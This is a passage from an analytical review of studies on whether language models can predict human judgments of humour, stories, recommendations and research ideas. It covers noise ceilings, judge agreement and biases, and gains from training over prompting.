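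The evidence of self-preference is stronger for Gemini than for GPT-5. Llama 3.3 70B, which became the main judge, later compared the same nine models on 300 headlines. It chose GPT-5's jokes 84.0% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-5 itself had, but Gemini's only 62.6% of the time. GPT-5 may simply have written jokes that most models rate highly.

Another failure came from an early version of the prompt, which encouraged extended reasoning about each pair of jokes. About 62% of the verdicts were ties. According to the researchers, the judge tended to call the jokes equal instead of choosing one. Similarly, students in Wilson and Schooler's study who evaluated every attribute of their courses then distinguished less between them.

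The replacement prompt told the judge to trust its first impression and to declare a tie only when the jokes were truly equal. The judge had to return a brief rationale, a verdict and labels from fixed lists, such as "wordplay" or "weak punchline", in one structured reply. The new prompt reduced the ties, but it changed the reasoning, the rule for ties and the format at once, so the long reasoning may not have been the only cause of the earlier ties. Fewer ties are not necessarily an improvement, because some pairs may be too close to call.

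In the final version, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B judged the same pairs of jokes, and the researchers varied which joke came first. The two judges' rankings of the nine joke-writing models had a Kendall's tau of 0.889, so they disagreed on only two of the 36 pairs of models. They also chose the same winner in 82.9% of individual comparisons. This agreement makes the ranking reproducible, but people might still rank the models differently, because two judges trained on similar text may both favor jokes that readers don't.

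Three people also judged 90 pairs in which both jokes were funny. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.416 among the three people, 0.432 with Llama's judgments added and 0.505 between the two models. At face value, Llama agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and the models agreed with each other more.

The alpha values may overstate agreement. The researchers describe each verdict's label as the name of the winning model. If they also calculated chance agreement over all nine names, raters who chose between the two jokes at random would agree half the time and still have an alpha of about 0.4. The human verdicts could then be close to chance on these pairs, and matching them would be little evidence that a judge is good.

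### Lists that lack the right item

Reranking can also fail because the best item never reached the list. Wang measured this by hiding each shopper's last purchase and checking whether the ranking put it near the top. For beauty products, the software's top 100 contained the hidden purchase for only 8.2% of shoppers, and the 30 products given to the language models contained it for 3.2%. With one right item per shopper, nDCG@10 is at most 1 when the item is on the list and 0 when it isn't. The average for any model reranking those 30 products therefore cannot exceed 0.032, a limit Wang calls the recall ceiling.

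When Wang added the missing purchase to every list, the score of Google's Gemma 3 4B on beauty products rose from 0.0065 to 0.086. No language model significantly beat the purchase-history software on beauty products, movies or electronics. Missing items only partly explain this, because the models also made poor use of the lists they had. On beauty products, they reached 4.9% to 15.7% of their ceiling, while leaving the software's order unchanged would have reached about 16%.

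A low limit on the possible score can also hide differences between prompts. When the list was guaranteed to include the right movie, a prompt asking for a direct ranking scored 0.081 and a basic CoT prompt scored 0.054. The difference disappeared with realistic lists, which might not include the right movie.

Longer lists did not solve the problem. On beauty products, GPT-4o mini scored 13% below the software with ten candidates and 54% below it with 200, even though the longer list contained the right item far more often. Native reasoning also seemed to lower scores. On movies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7% below the software without reasoning and 43% below with it. Only the 43% deficit was statistically significant, but the tests had little power because only 15 to 40 of the 500 shoppers in a typical test had a score above zero.

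In recommendation, unlike in joke ranking, the reference answer is one purchase by one person, so an excellent suggestion that the shopper didn't buy counts as an error. The recall ceiling also can't explain the manga results, because those shortlists did contain panels that raters had liked.

### Stronger models and a factual answer

Joint reranking worked better on a task that depends on expert judgment. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 184 lead authors of 207 computer science papers mark which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so. These judgments are partly subjective. On one paper with three annotators, the coauthors marked only 43% to 60% of the papers the first author chose.

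Kim and colleagues used an embedding model to retrieve 20 candidate papers for each research question, then had a language model rank them all in one prompt. Stronger models generally ranked them better, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Weaker models improved little on the embedding model's order, and on questions about a specific subfield they could do worse. The researchers then replaced some unhelpful candidates with helpful papers that the retrieval had missed. The stronger models gained more from this, so a good ranking model helps more when the shortlist is good.

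One reason for the difference from the manga study may be that similarity was a poorer guide here. The helpful papers were no more similar to the question than related papers that the authors had rejected, so a capable reader had more room to improve on similarity. Fable 5.1 may also have had an unfair advantage, because its training data probably included many of the finished papers, which cite 95.5% of the helpful papers for the projects' central questions.

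Two search agents built on Fable 5.1 offer a rough comparison of separate and joint judgment. One scored each paper it found from 0 to 10 in a separate prompt, and the other ranked its papers together at the end. The agent that scored papers separately had an nDCG@20 of 0.36 on the central questions and 0.41 on subfield questions, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for the agent that ranked them together. This slightly favours joint ranking, but the second agent also planned its search differently and could choose from up to 150 papers, compared with 60 for the first.

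*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) tested reranking on a question with a factual answer. Given an anonymous peer review, the system had to find the reviewer's own submission among a median of 414 papers from the same research area. A statistical model first picked the 20 submissions that best matched the review in content and writing style. A language model then scored each of the 20 separately, and the system combined these scores with the statistical model's.

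| Reranker | Right submission ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.4% |

The shortlist contained the right submission for 67.4% of the reviews, so Astra ranked it first in about five out of six cases where it could. Similar candidates therefore don't hinder a strong model much when the question has a factual answer, at least when the model reads them one at a time.

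Wang and Luo also tried putting all 20 candidates in one prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer, was 0.370 this way, compared with 0.364 without reranking. Wang and Luo count this as a failure of the joint format because GPT-6 Luna reached 0.445 by scoring candidates separately. But Luna is a different model and could reason before answering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reached 0.364 when it scored the candidates separately without reasoning, so the joint format may not have been the problem.

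The strongest model in the manga study was GPT-5, and the results for Astra and Fable 5.1 are a reason not to generalise from that study to newer models, which might choose better from the same shortlists. They also might not, because a stronger model can find more evidence about who wrote a review but may have no more evidence about which panel five strangers found funny.

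## How much of the limit is human disagreement

The strong version of the ratings view is that models already predict human ratings about as well as anything could. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's score with the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score.

### Calculating the noise ceiling

Suppose a reader's rating of a joke is the average that all readers would give it, plus that reader's own departure from the average. Let *T* be the variance of the true averages across jokes and *D* the variance of the departures. If the departures are independent, two readers' ratings of the same jokes correlate at

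r = T / (T + D),

which is the reliability of a single rater. Averaging *k* readers leaves *T* unchanged but reduces the variance of the departures to D/k. The reliability of the average rating is therefore

R = T / (T + D/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The best possible predictor would predict each joke's true average rating. Its correlation with the average of *k* ratings would be T / √(T(T + D/k)), which equals √R. No predictor can be expected to do better, although one may by luck on a small set of jokes.

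If r is 0.2, five raters give R = 1/1.8 = 0.56 and a ceiling of about 0.75. Twenty raters give R = 4/4.8 = 0.83 and a ceiling of about 0.91. The table shows the ceiling for other values.

| Reliability of one rater (r) | 1 rater | 5 raters | 20 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

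A model can predict the average rating even when individuals disagree strongly, if enough people have rated each item. Some *New Yorker* captions have thousands of ratings, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4 Turbo reached only about 70% on pairwise caption tests.

The ceiling is also higher than the agreement between two people. If two readers' ratings correlate at r = 0.2, a perfect predictor of the average rating would correlate with either reader's ratings at 0.45. A model can therefore agree with people better than they agree with one another and still have a lot of room to improve.

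Noise also makes the benefit of a better prompt look smaller. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's correlation with the true averages from 0.5 to 0.6. With five raters and an r of 0.2, the measured correlation rises only from 0.37 to 0.45. With one rater it rises from 0.22 to 0.27, which a small study would probably miss.

In a pairwise comparison where 70% of readers prefer joke A to joke B, a model that always answers A will match a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. Two random readers agree on this pair only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the model is instead compared with the majority vote of five random readers, the maximum rises to 84%, because a majority of five picks A more often than a single reader does.

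### Baseball fans and information missing from the text

A predictor's accuracy can also be limited when its input leaves out something the rating depends on. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) studied 9,961 surveys that fans of five Major League Baseball teams filled in after a game. A model predicted each fan's rating of the experience, from 0 to 10, using only the fan's written comments about it.

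The plain prompt asked for a prediction and a short summary of the evidence. The customised prompt told the model to look first for an explicit overall verdict, then weigh good points against bad, and not to lower a fan's rating much for minor complaints. It also required a written rationale.

| Prompt | Model | Exactly right | Within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 |
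| Customised | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 |
| Customised | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 |
| Customised | GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 |

The customised prompt increased the share of predictions within one point by only two percentage points, and the other two models did no better with it. The wording of the comments mattered far more. With the best combination, predictions were within one point for 86% of comments whose only recognisable sentiment words were positive and 44% of those with only negative ones.

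Hong and colleagues conclude that most of the limit comes from the text, because fans don't say how much each complaint mattered to them. One fan described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor. The model predicted a rating of 4, which another fan could have given with the same comment, but this fan gave the game an 8.

This problem differs from disagreement between raters because each fan is the only authority on their own rating. Surveying more fans would not show how the first fan weighed the vendor against the win.

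The evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the paper's title suggests. About 65% of the fans gave an 8, 9 or 10, so a program that ignored the comments and always answered 9 would have been within one point that often. Accuracy within one point therefore barely measures what the models learned from the comments. Average error is a better measure, because no constant answer could have brought that error below about 1.9.

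The best combination's predictions also tended to be too low. They were 0.83 points too low on average, as were 86% of its misses of more than one point. Hong and colleagues attribute part of this to a bias that models may pick up from product reviews, where complaints usually come with low scores. A researcher could correct much of this bias by adding a constant to every prediction. This would not change the order of the fans, so the study provides little evidence of how well the models could rank them.

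Testing four combinations of prompt and model also can't show that the comments lack the information needed to predict their ratings more accurately. A model trained on thousands of rated comments might learn how fans tend to weigh a long queue against a win, but the researchers did not compare their prompts with such a model.

### How much of the manga result is luck

The votes on manga panels are harder to predict because the raters agreed no more often than chance. When Kohita and Yoshioka had models choose panels from shortlists, the models fell well short of the best possible score, which comes from always picking the panel with the most "funny" votes.

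A rough calculation, which is not part of the study, suggests that luck could account for nearly all of this best possible score. Suppose every panel were equally funny and each vote had a 0.255 probability of being "funny", the study's average for a random panel. Some panels would still get three or four "funny" votes by chance. The chance that a panel gets at most *j* such votes is F(j), so the expected score of the luckiest of *n* panels is

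(1/5) Σ (1 − F(j)ⁿ), summed over j = 0 to 4.

This gives 0.46 for four panels and 0.54 for eight, close to the reported 0.48 and 0.55. The shortlisted panels were those closest in meaning to the post, so they were probably somewhat funnier than average. If they averaged 0.30, luck alone would give 0.51 and 0.60, both above the reported values.

The gap between GPT-5's score and the best possible score is very weak evidence that GPT-5 failed to pick funnier panels, because no model could predict which of several equally funny panels would get more votes by chance.

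The same problem affects the later experiments, where each set contained a favourite with at least four "funny" votes. By chance alone, about 1.7% of panels would get that many votes, or roughly seven per post. If most of the favourites were ordinary panels that got their votes by chance, that would explain why crowdworkers picked them no more reliably than the models did.

But the votes are not pure noise, because GPT-5's choices from all 400 panels beat random choice by 0.07, far more than the margin of error. Small real differences between panels could explain this lead. If the panels' true shares of "funny" votes had a standard deviation of only 0.024, the funniest of 400 would be expected to score about 0.07 above average. Kappa would then be about 0.003, so raters would still seem not to agree at all. GPT-5 would already be at the ceiling in that case, but if the real differences are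 larger, it is below the ceiling.

The study's own figures make this hard to settle because they don't fit together. Kohita and Yoshioka report that all five raters agreed on 20.4% of pairs and that four of the five agreed on another 21.8%. The remaining 57.8% must have had two or three "funny" votes, and so a score of 0.4 or 0.6. Even if every split went the less funny way, the average over all pairs would be

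0.578 × 0.4 + 0.218 × 0.2 = 0.275.

A random choice should score the same as this average, but the reported random baseline is 0.255, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If four raters had agreed on about 45% of pairs instead of 21.8%, the kappa, the share of unanimous pairs and the random baseline would be consistent. If the shares are right and the baseline is wrong, the kappa implies an average of about 0.31, and luck would explain even more of the best possible score.

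The kappa of −0.022 is also puzzling, because independent votes on 100,000 pairs should give a kappa of zero or more, with a standard error of about 0.001. Probably either the votes were not independent or the calculation contains an error. Anyone using this dataset to compare prompts should first recalculate these figures from the individual votes.

### Where people agree and models do not

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025), another study of Japanese humour, found that models don't always do well where people agree, so noise isn't the whole explanation. The study used Oogiri, a comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a set topic. One topic is a taxi driver who has awakened, and in one answer the driver offers to make a traffic jam disappear.

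For each of 200 topics, the researchers took the answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest on a website. They added a popular answer taken from a different topic, a deliberately serious answer and three jokes written by models. Four people rated how funny each answer was on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the same answers using the same definitions. The table shows the average ratings for the human-written answers.

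| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written for another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The raters, who had never seen the votes, put the website's three groups in the same order as its voters had, with gaps of more than 0.6 points. Random ratings would not reproduce the voters' preferences in this way. The models hardly distinguished between the groups. Gemini rated answers to the wrong topic almost as funny as the most popular answers to the right one.

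Across all the answers, the models' funniness ratings had a correlation (rho) of only 0.17 to 0.27 with the human ratings. Sakabe and colleagues don't report how well the individual raters agreed, so the ceiling can't be calculated with the usual formula, but the averages and spreads they report are enough to estimate a rough lower limit on it. A predictor that gave each of the eight kinds of answer its average human rating would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.64 with the human ratings. One that only marked down the answers written for another topic would reach about 0.38. The models' Pearson correlations were 0.24 to 0.29.

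The models therefore missed something that people agreed on and that is easy to put into words. The prompt asked for a separate rating of relevance, and on average the models rated the misplaced answers as less relevant, but they didn't lower their funniness ratings for irrelevance. Adding one guideline to the prompt might fix this, as the method view would predict, but the researchers tried only one evaluation prompt, which included no examples and didn't ask for reasoning.

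The models' funniness ratings may also have depended on different qualities than people's did. Of the other qualities the raters scored, relatability was most closely related to people's funniness ratings, while novelty was most closely related to the models'. A popular answer to one topic seems very novel when it appears under the wrong topic. These are only correlations, but random disagreement among people can't explain a consistent difference in which qualities people and models rate as funny.

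Noise may explain more within each group. Among the answers with the most votes, the models' ratings had almost no correlation with people's (between −0.04 and 0.06). These answers were all fairly funny, and four raters may not have been enough to separate them.

Modarres and colleagues' ratings of Persian literary texts support the same conclusion. Given how reliable the ratings are, a model's agreement with them could reach at most about 0.63 for both originality and attractiveness, so disagreement among the raters can't explain why models did so much worse on attractiveness than on originality.

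### Judges that match the experts

Newer models do better on research ideas. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three human experts score 72 AI research ideas on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts did not know which system had produced each idea. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B at 0.43.

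Astra was judging its own work, since all the ideas came from systems running on it. A general preference for its own ideas wouldn't inflate the correlation, because it would raise every score. The difference between 0.59 and 0.57 is too small to mean much, since a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.08 with 72 ideas.

A model can match the experts and still have room to improve. If r is 0.57, a perfect predictor would correlate with a single expert's scores at about 0.75 and with the average of the three at about 0.89. If Liu and colleagues compared Astra with one expert at a time, it did about as well as another expert would. If they compared it with the average, it did somewhat worse than another expert, who would be expected to reach about 0.67. In both cases, Astra did worse than a perfect predictor would.

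Qwen and Astra were scored against the same expert ratings, so disagreement among the experts can't explain why Qwen scored 0.16 lower. Agreement was lowest on soundness, both among the experts and between the experts and every model. Soundness was also the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Expert disagreement and limited model ability can therefore affect the same task.

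Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, collected far more votes by having 105 computer science researchers choose the better of two AI-written research proposals, without knowing which system wrote which. When at least two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Fourteen LLM judges matched the experts' votes between 59.5% (GPT-4o) and 72.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview) of the time. Random guessing would score about 50.6%.

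Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that LLM judges can't yet reliably reproduce expert preferences. But in their data, a second expert couldn't either, and every judge matched the votes more often than a second expert did.

The 72.6% accuracy of Gemini, the best judge, can't be directly comparable to the experts' 56.8% agreement rate, because it exceeds the limit that rate implies. If two experts agree 56.8% of the time, a judge can average at most about 68% accuracy against a single expert's vote, and only if every pair splits the experts about 68 to 32. The limit is lower if the experts agree more on some pairs than on others.

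One reason may be that they cover different pairs. When the researchers retested some judges on 500 comparisons, Claude 4.5 Opus scored about 69%, compared with 64.6% on the full set. Ties may be another reason. For about 11% of the pairs, experts called a tie or said both proposals were bad, and the paper counts these verdicts as half a vote for each side. If the agreement figure instead counted a tie as agreement only when both experts chose it, the limit could be as high as about 78%.

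The paper's other measure of agreement, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality, makes the limit even less certain. If experts used two answers about equally often, that alpha would mean they agreed about 80% of the time, and the limit could be close to 90%. The best judges are either at the limit or far below it, depending on which agreement figure is right.

The votes are much more useful for comparing the systems that wrote the proposals. Chen and colleagues recalculated their leaderboard 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, and the correlation with the full leaderboard averaged 0.98. The half and full panels share votes, which raises this figure, but each system took part in several hundred comparisons, so most of the noise averages out. Researchers can therefore reliably tell which of two systems the experts prefer, even without being able to predict one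 expert's vote on a single pair.

Agreement with people can also come from biases that people and models share. When two systems were about equally strong, the experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time and the model judges 58.9%. A preference like this doesn't average out, so it counts as signal in the noise ceiling.

### Random error and lasting differences in taste

The formula for the noise ceiling counts every departure from the average as noise. Some departures are accidents, such as when a reader is tired or clicks the wrong button. Others come from lasting differences in taste, such as a dislike of puns.

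Suppose half of the readers always give the joke about the self-help book (C) a 5 and the other half always give it a 1, while every reader wavers between 2 and 4 on the joke about the cat's chair (D). Both jokes average 3, and a thousand more ratings would not change that. But a model given data on which readers like puns could predict every rating of joke C exactly, which no such data would allow for joke D.

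If the same people rate the same items twice, we can split the variance of the departures, *D*, into lasting taste, *S*, and momentary error, *M*. The correlation between two people's ratings is still *T* / (*T* + *S* + *M*), but the correlation between one person's two sets of ratings is (*T* + *S*) / (*T* + *S* + *M*). If these correlations are 0.2 and 0.7, taste accounts for 50% of the total variance and error for 30%. A model that predicts only the average rating can then correlate at most 0.45 with one person's ratings. A model that also predicts that person's taste can reach √0.7, or about 0.84.

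Some evidence suggests that lasting differences between raters matter. Chochlakis and colleagues found that models given one rater's labels as examples predicted most raters better than they predicted the pooled labels, which would be unlikely if the raters had differed only by accident. The baseball fans may also differ in lasting ways. If some fans are never bothered by long queues, their earlier ratings would supply some of the information missing from their comments.

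Nobody knows how much of the disagreement over the manga panels is taste and how much is error. If most of it is taste, the chance-level kappa means only that no single panel suits everyone, and examples of what one person finds funny might improve the predictions a great deal. If most of it is error, those examples would be as noisy as the votes they are meant to help predict. A prompt with averaged ratings can't distinguish these cases, because averaging removes the differences in taste that the model would need to learn.

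## Whether training on human preferences succeeds where prompts fail

If no prompt brings a model's ranking of jokes close to the readers' ranking, a researcher can train that same model on some of the readers' ratings and test it on jokes it has not seen. A large gain would rule out both noisy ratings and a lack of capacity as the reason the prompts failed.

Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret, because the trained and prompted models differed in more than their training. Examples include the comparisons with Demux on emotion labels and in SemEval-2026 Task 5 on word meanings.

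### One model judging captions, prompted and trained

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* makes this comparison using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the *New Yorker* captions. The researchers used 279 contests for training and 100 for testing. They tried to improve the model's understanding of the cartoon, its reasoning about the joke and its grasp of the voters' taste.

GPT-4o worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, and 23.5% of these contained errors, such as calling a snake a turtle. Correcting them raised its accuracy from 70% to 73%. The researchers then added explanations of why each caption was funny. Accuracy rose to 76% with explanations by OpenAI's o1-preview but fell to 71% with GPT-4o's own. They also told GPT-4o to judge as one of nine characters, including a literature student and the contest's founder. It did best as a female lawyer, scoring 76.5%, compared with 73.5%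 without a character.

These gains from prompting may not be real. The test of characters used only 200 pairs, which gives a standard error of about three points, and the best of nine attempts will usually score well by chance. On the main test, GPT-4o scored 67.3% with the explanations, five examples and the best character. Earlier researchers had reached about 67% without these additions.

Training made a much larger difference. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions and tested it on new cartoons. The results are below.

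| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, trained without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, trained with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five human experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five human experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best human expert | 85.3% | 68% |

Training with explanations added 15 points on the easier pairs and 9 on the harder ones. The crowd's votes therefore contained a pattern that GPT-4o could learn through training but had not picked up from the prompts. Explanations may also be more useful to a trained model, since they added three points here on a test large enough to detect that difference. The corrected descriptions added about one point.

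The comparison with experts is less exact. The five experts included well-known cartoonists and editors, and the best of them was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. They judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so the standard error of their majority vote is above five percentage points. They also saw the cartoons themselves and chose the caption they found funnier, while GPT-4o was trained to predict the crowd's choice. The trained model matches the crowd about as often as an expert's own choices do, but this does not show that it understands humour as well as an expert.

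In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) found a similar gain for short stories. They had models predict which of two stories, written by Reddit users for the same premise, got more upvotes. The winning story was always the newer one, so it did not win by having more time to collect votes. Among the prompted models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 73%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached 58%. A Llama model of the same size reached 78% after training on 43,827 older pairs.

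A model trained to write its reasoning before the verdict reached only 72% accuracy on the test. It was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which scored 70% itself, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models could pick the best of four stories. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, a larger model given only a prompt, scored 66.3%, above the trained Llama but below the trained Qwen. These results are weaker evidence about human taste because, for most of the test stories, four language models voted on the ranking and people only checked it.

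### Training on other people's preferences

Many models trained as judges were not trained on the kind of ratings they have to predict. For example, developers train reward models to score answers the way people do, then use the scores to train chatbots. Most of the ratings used to train reward models concern general helpfulness or correctness.

*Beyond Correctness* tested whether such models can judge creative writing. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, from poems to advertisements. The researchers had 20 models write five responses to each request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The dataset includes only pairs where at least two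 of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too different.

Correctness could therefore hardly determine which text was better, but length still could. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792.

The 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9% accuracy; guessing would give 50%. They ranged from 42.0% for OpenAI's o3 in Chinese to 68.7% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro in English. Models with stronger reasoning were no more accurate. The table shows the seven reward models.

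| Reward model | Reasons first? | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The four models that score a text directly averaged 52.7%, no better than the prompted judges. One of their English results is probably a copying error, since AceMath and Skywork Gemma have identical scores in seven of the eight genres.

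The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the score for reward models that reason first, but only one model scored that, and in only one language. The three models average 64.6% across both languages. The researchers conclude that judging subjective quality may require reasoning. Yet the two DeepSeek-Qwen models also reason first, and neither did better than the best prompted judges. The Qwen2.5 model's lead is more likely due to its starting model, its training or a preference for longer texts than to reasoning.

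The paper also stresses how much each model's accuracy varies between genres, but some genres had very few pairs. Judging by the scores, Chinese poetry had about 11, so AceMath's 18.2% there probably came from two correct answers.

None of the seven models had learned from these annotators' ratings, and AceMath was built to judge mathematics. Their scores therefore show that training on other preferences often doesn't transfer to creative writing, but they don't show that training fails there. Xia and colleagues found similar results with eight existing reward models, which picked the best of four stories between 14.9% and 49.7% of the time. Four of the eight did worse than guessing.

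Newer prompted judges have not solved the problem either. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), seven models scored between 51% and 64% on part of WritingPreferenceBench. Native reasoning raised Qwen3-32B from 61.6% to 63.9%, a gain within the margin of error. Written criteria helped only GPT-5.2, which rose from 52.7% to 57.2%. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-5.2 with the plain prompt chose the same position both times in 46% of pairs. Stronger models have been released since the study.

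### Where training hardly helped

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,794 choices that LMArena users made between two chatbot answers to creative or everyday requests. Training Qwen3-4B on these choices raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 64.6% on new topics. On a second test set, which held back certain kinds of criteria, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 62.3%. None of seven existing reward models reached 70%.

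The ratings view explains this well. Each choice came from a single user, and users wanted contradictory things, such as long, detailed answers or short, direct ones. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time. The caption training used a similar amount of data, but its pairs came from far apart in a ranking that combined many voters' opinions. The users' requests also covered far more topics than cartoon captions do.

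Jia and colleagues then included criteria for judging the answers in the prompt. Qwen3-4B averaged 75.7% on new topics and GPT-4.1 84.6%, while a trained version of Qwen3-4B reached 95.6%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the models predict taste, because GPT-4o had written the criteria after reading both answers. If one answer is short and the criterion is a preference for concise answers, the model only has to recognise the short one.

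For each pair of answers in the experiment, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that favoured the user's choice and one that favoured the rejected answer. GPT-4.1 followed the first set 95.7% of the time and the second 89.3%. Even with explicit instructions, it leaned towards the answer people usually prefer, as the prior view would predict. After training, Qwen3-4B did not show this gap and followed the two sets 97.0% and 97.5% of the time.

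### Learning to predict without learning to reason

A related test is to predict which of two research ideas will work better. Experiments eventually show the answer, but predicting it takes judgment that researchers find hard to put into words. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models two ideas from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea regardless of which was shown first.

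| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompted | 51.4% |
| Trained on 6,000 outcomes | 77.0% |
| Trained on its own reasoning, chosen at random | 48.0% |
| Trained on its own reasoning, chosen by a model | 47.8% |

For the last two rows, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write several chains of reasoning for each training pair and kept only those that ended in the right answer. This method has worked in mathematics, but a model that is guessing will often reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a filter that checks only the answer will keep that reasoning. This would happen with jokes if the model's explanations had little to do with why people laughed.

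*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the test with much smaller models and 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Qwen3-8B scored 20.1% with a direct prompt and 25.3% with native reasoning, while guessing separately in each order would score 25%. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason lowered its score from 30.0% to 27.4%. After training on outcomes, Qwen3-8B reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

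Training Qwen3-8B to imitate reasoning again helped much less. It reached 37.5% with 170 explanations from papers, and about 25.5% with 2,738 examples based on GPT-5's reasoning, even though GPT-5 had answered all of them correctly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions then raised these two versions to about 71% and 69%. Another version, with no explanations to imitate, reached 72.7% but stopped writing any real reasoning during training. The gain seems to have come from learning the outcomes, and the written reasoning contributed little.

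### Whose taste a trained judge learns

A trained judge may score well by learning one group's habits or by relying on a feature unrelated to quality, such as length. In Fein and colleagues' Reddit data, the more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs. They balanced both the training and test data by removing pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A small model trained on about a million unbalanced pairs strongly preferred longer stories and scored only 70% on the balanced test, lower than the same model trained on the 43,827 balanced pairs. An unbalanced test might have hidden this problem, because favoring longer stories would have raised the model's score.

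Fein and colleagues tested whether their judge had learned only Reddit users' tastes. For each of 40 premises, the judge picked the best and worst of many AI-written stories, and 46 crowdworkers in the US and the UK chose between the two. The crowdworkers preferred the judge's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance. Some of the learned taste therefore carried over to new readers. The 57% is lower than the 78% on Reddit, but single readers are harder to predict than vote totals, and stories by the same models may also be more alike.

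Mule and colleagues' judge lost more accuracy on new material. They had trained it on language-processing research, and its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7% on pairs of ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry. GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 46.0%, so the trained model no longer had a lead. The trained model's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers paraphrased the winning idea, so it did not depend much on wording. But it favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. This preference may be reasonable, because newer methods are often better, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two new ideas.

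Neither objection undermines the caption result as a test of predicting the ratings. Even if GPT-4o learned only the habits of *New Yorker* voters, those habits were a predictable part of the ratings that the prompts had missed. The objections matter more if the goal is to judge humour in general. Reddit's users, for example, are reported to be more often male, educated and middle-aged than the public, so a judge trained on their votes may serve other readers badly.

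### Revealing an ability or adding one

Training can raise a score by revealing an existing ability or by adding a new one. GPT-4o may already have had information about what *New Yorker* readers like but judged by some other standard until training redirected it. Or it may have had little such information and learned the readers' taste from the 5,580 pairs. The score rises by the same amount in both cases.

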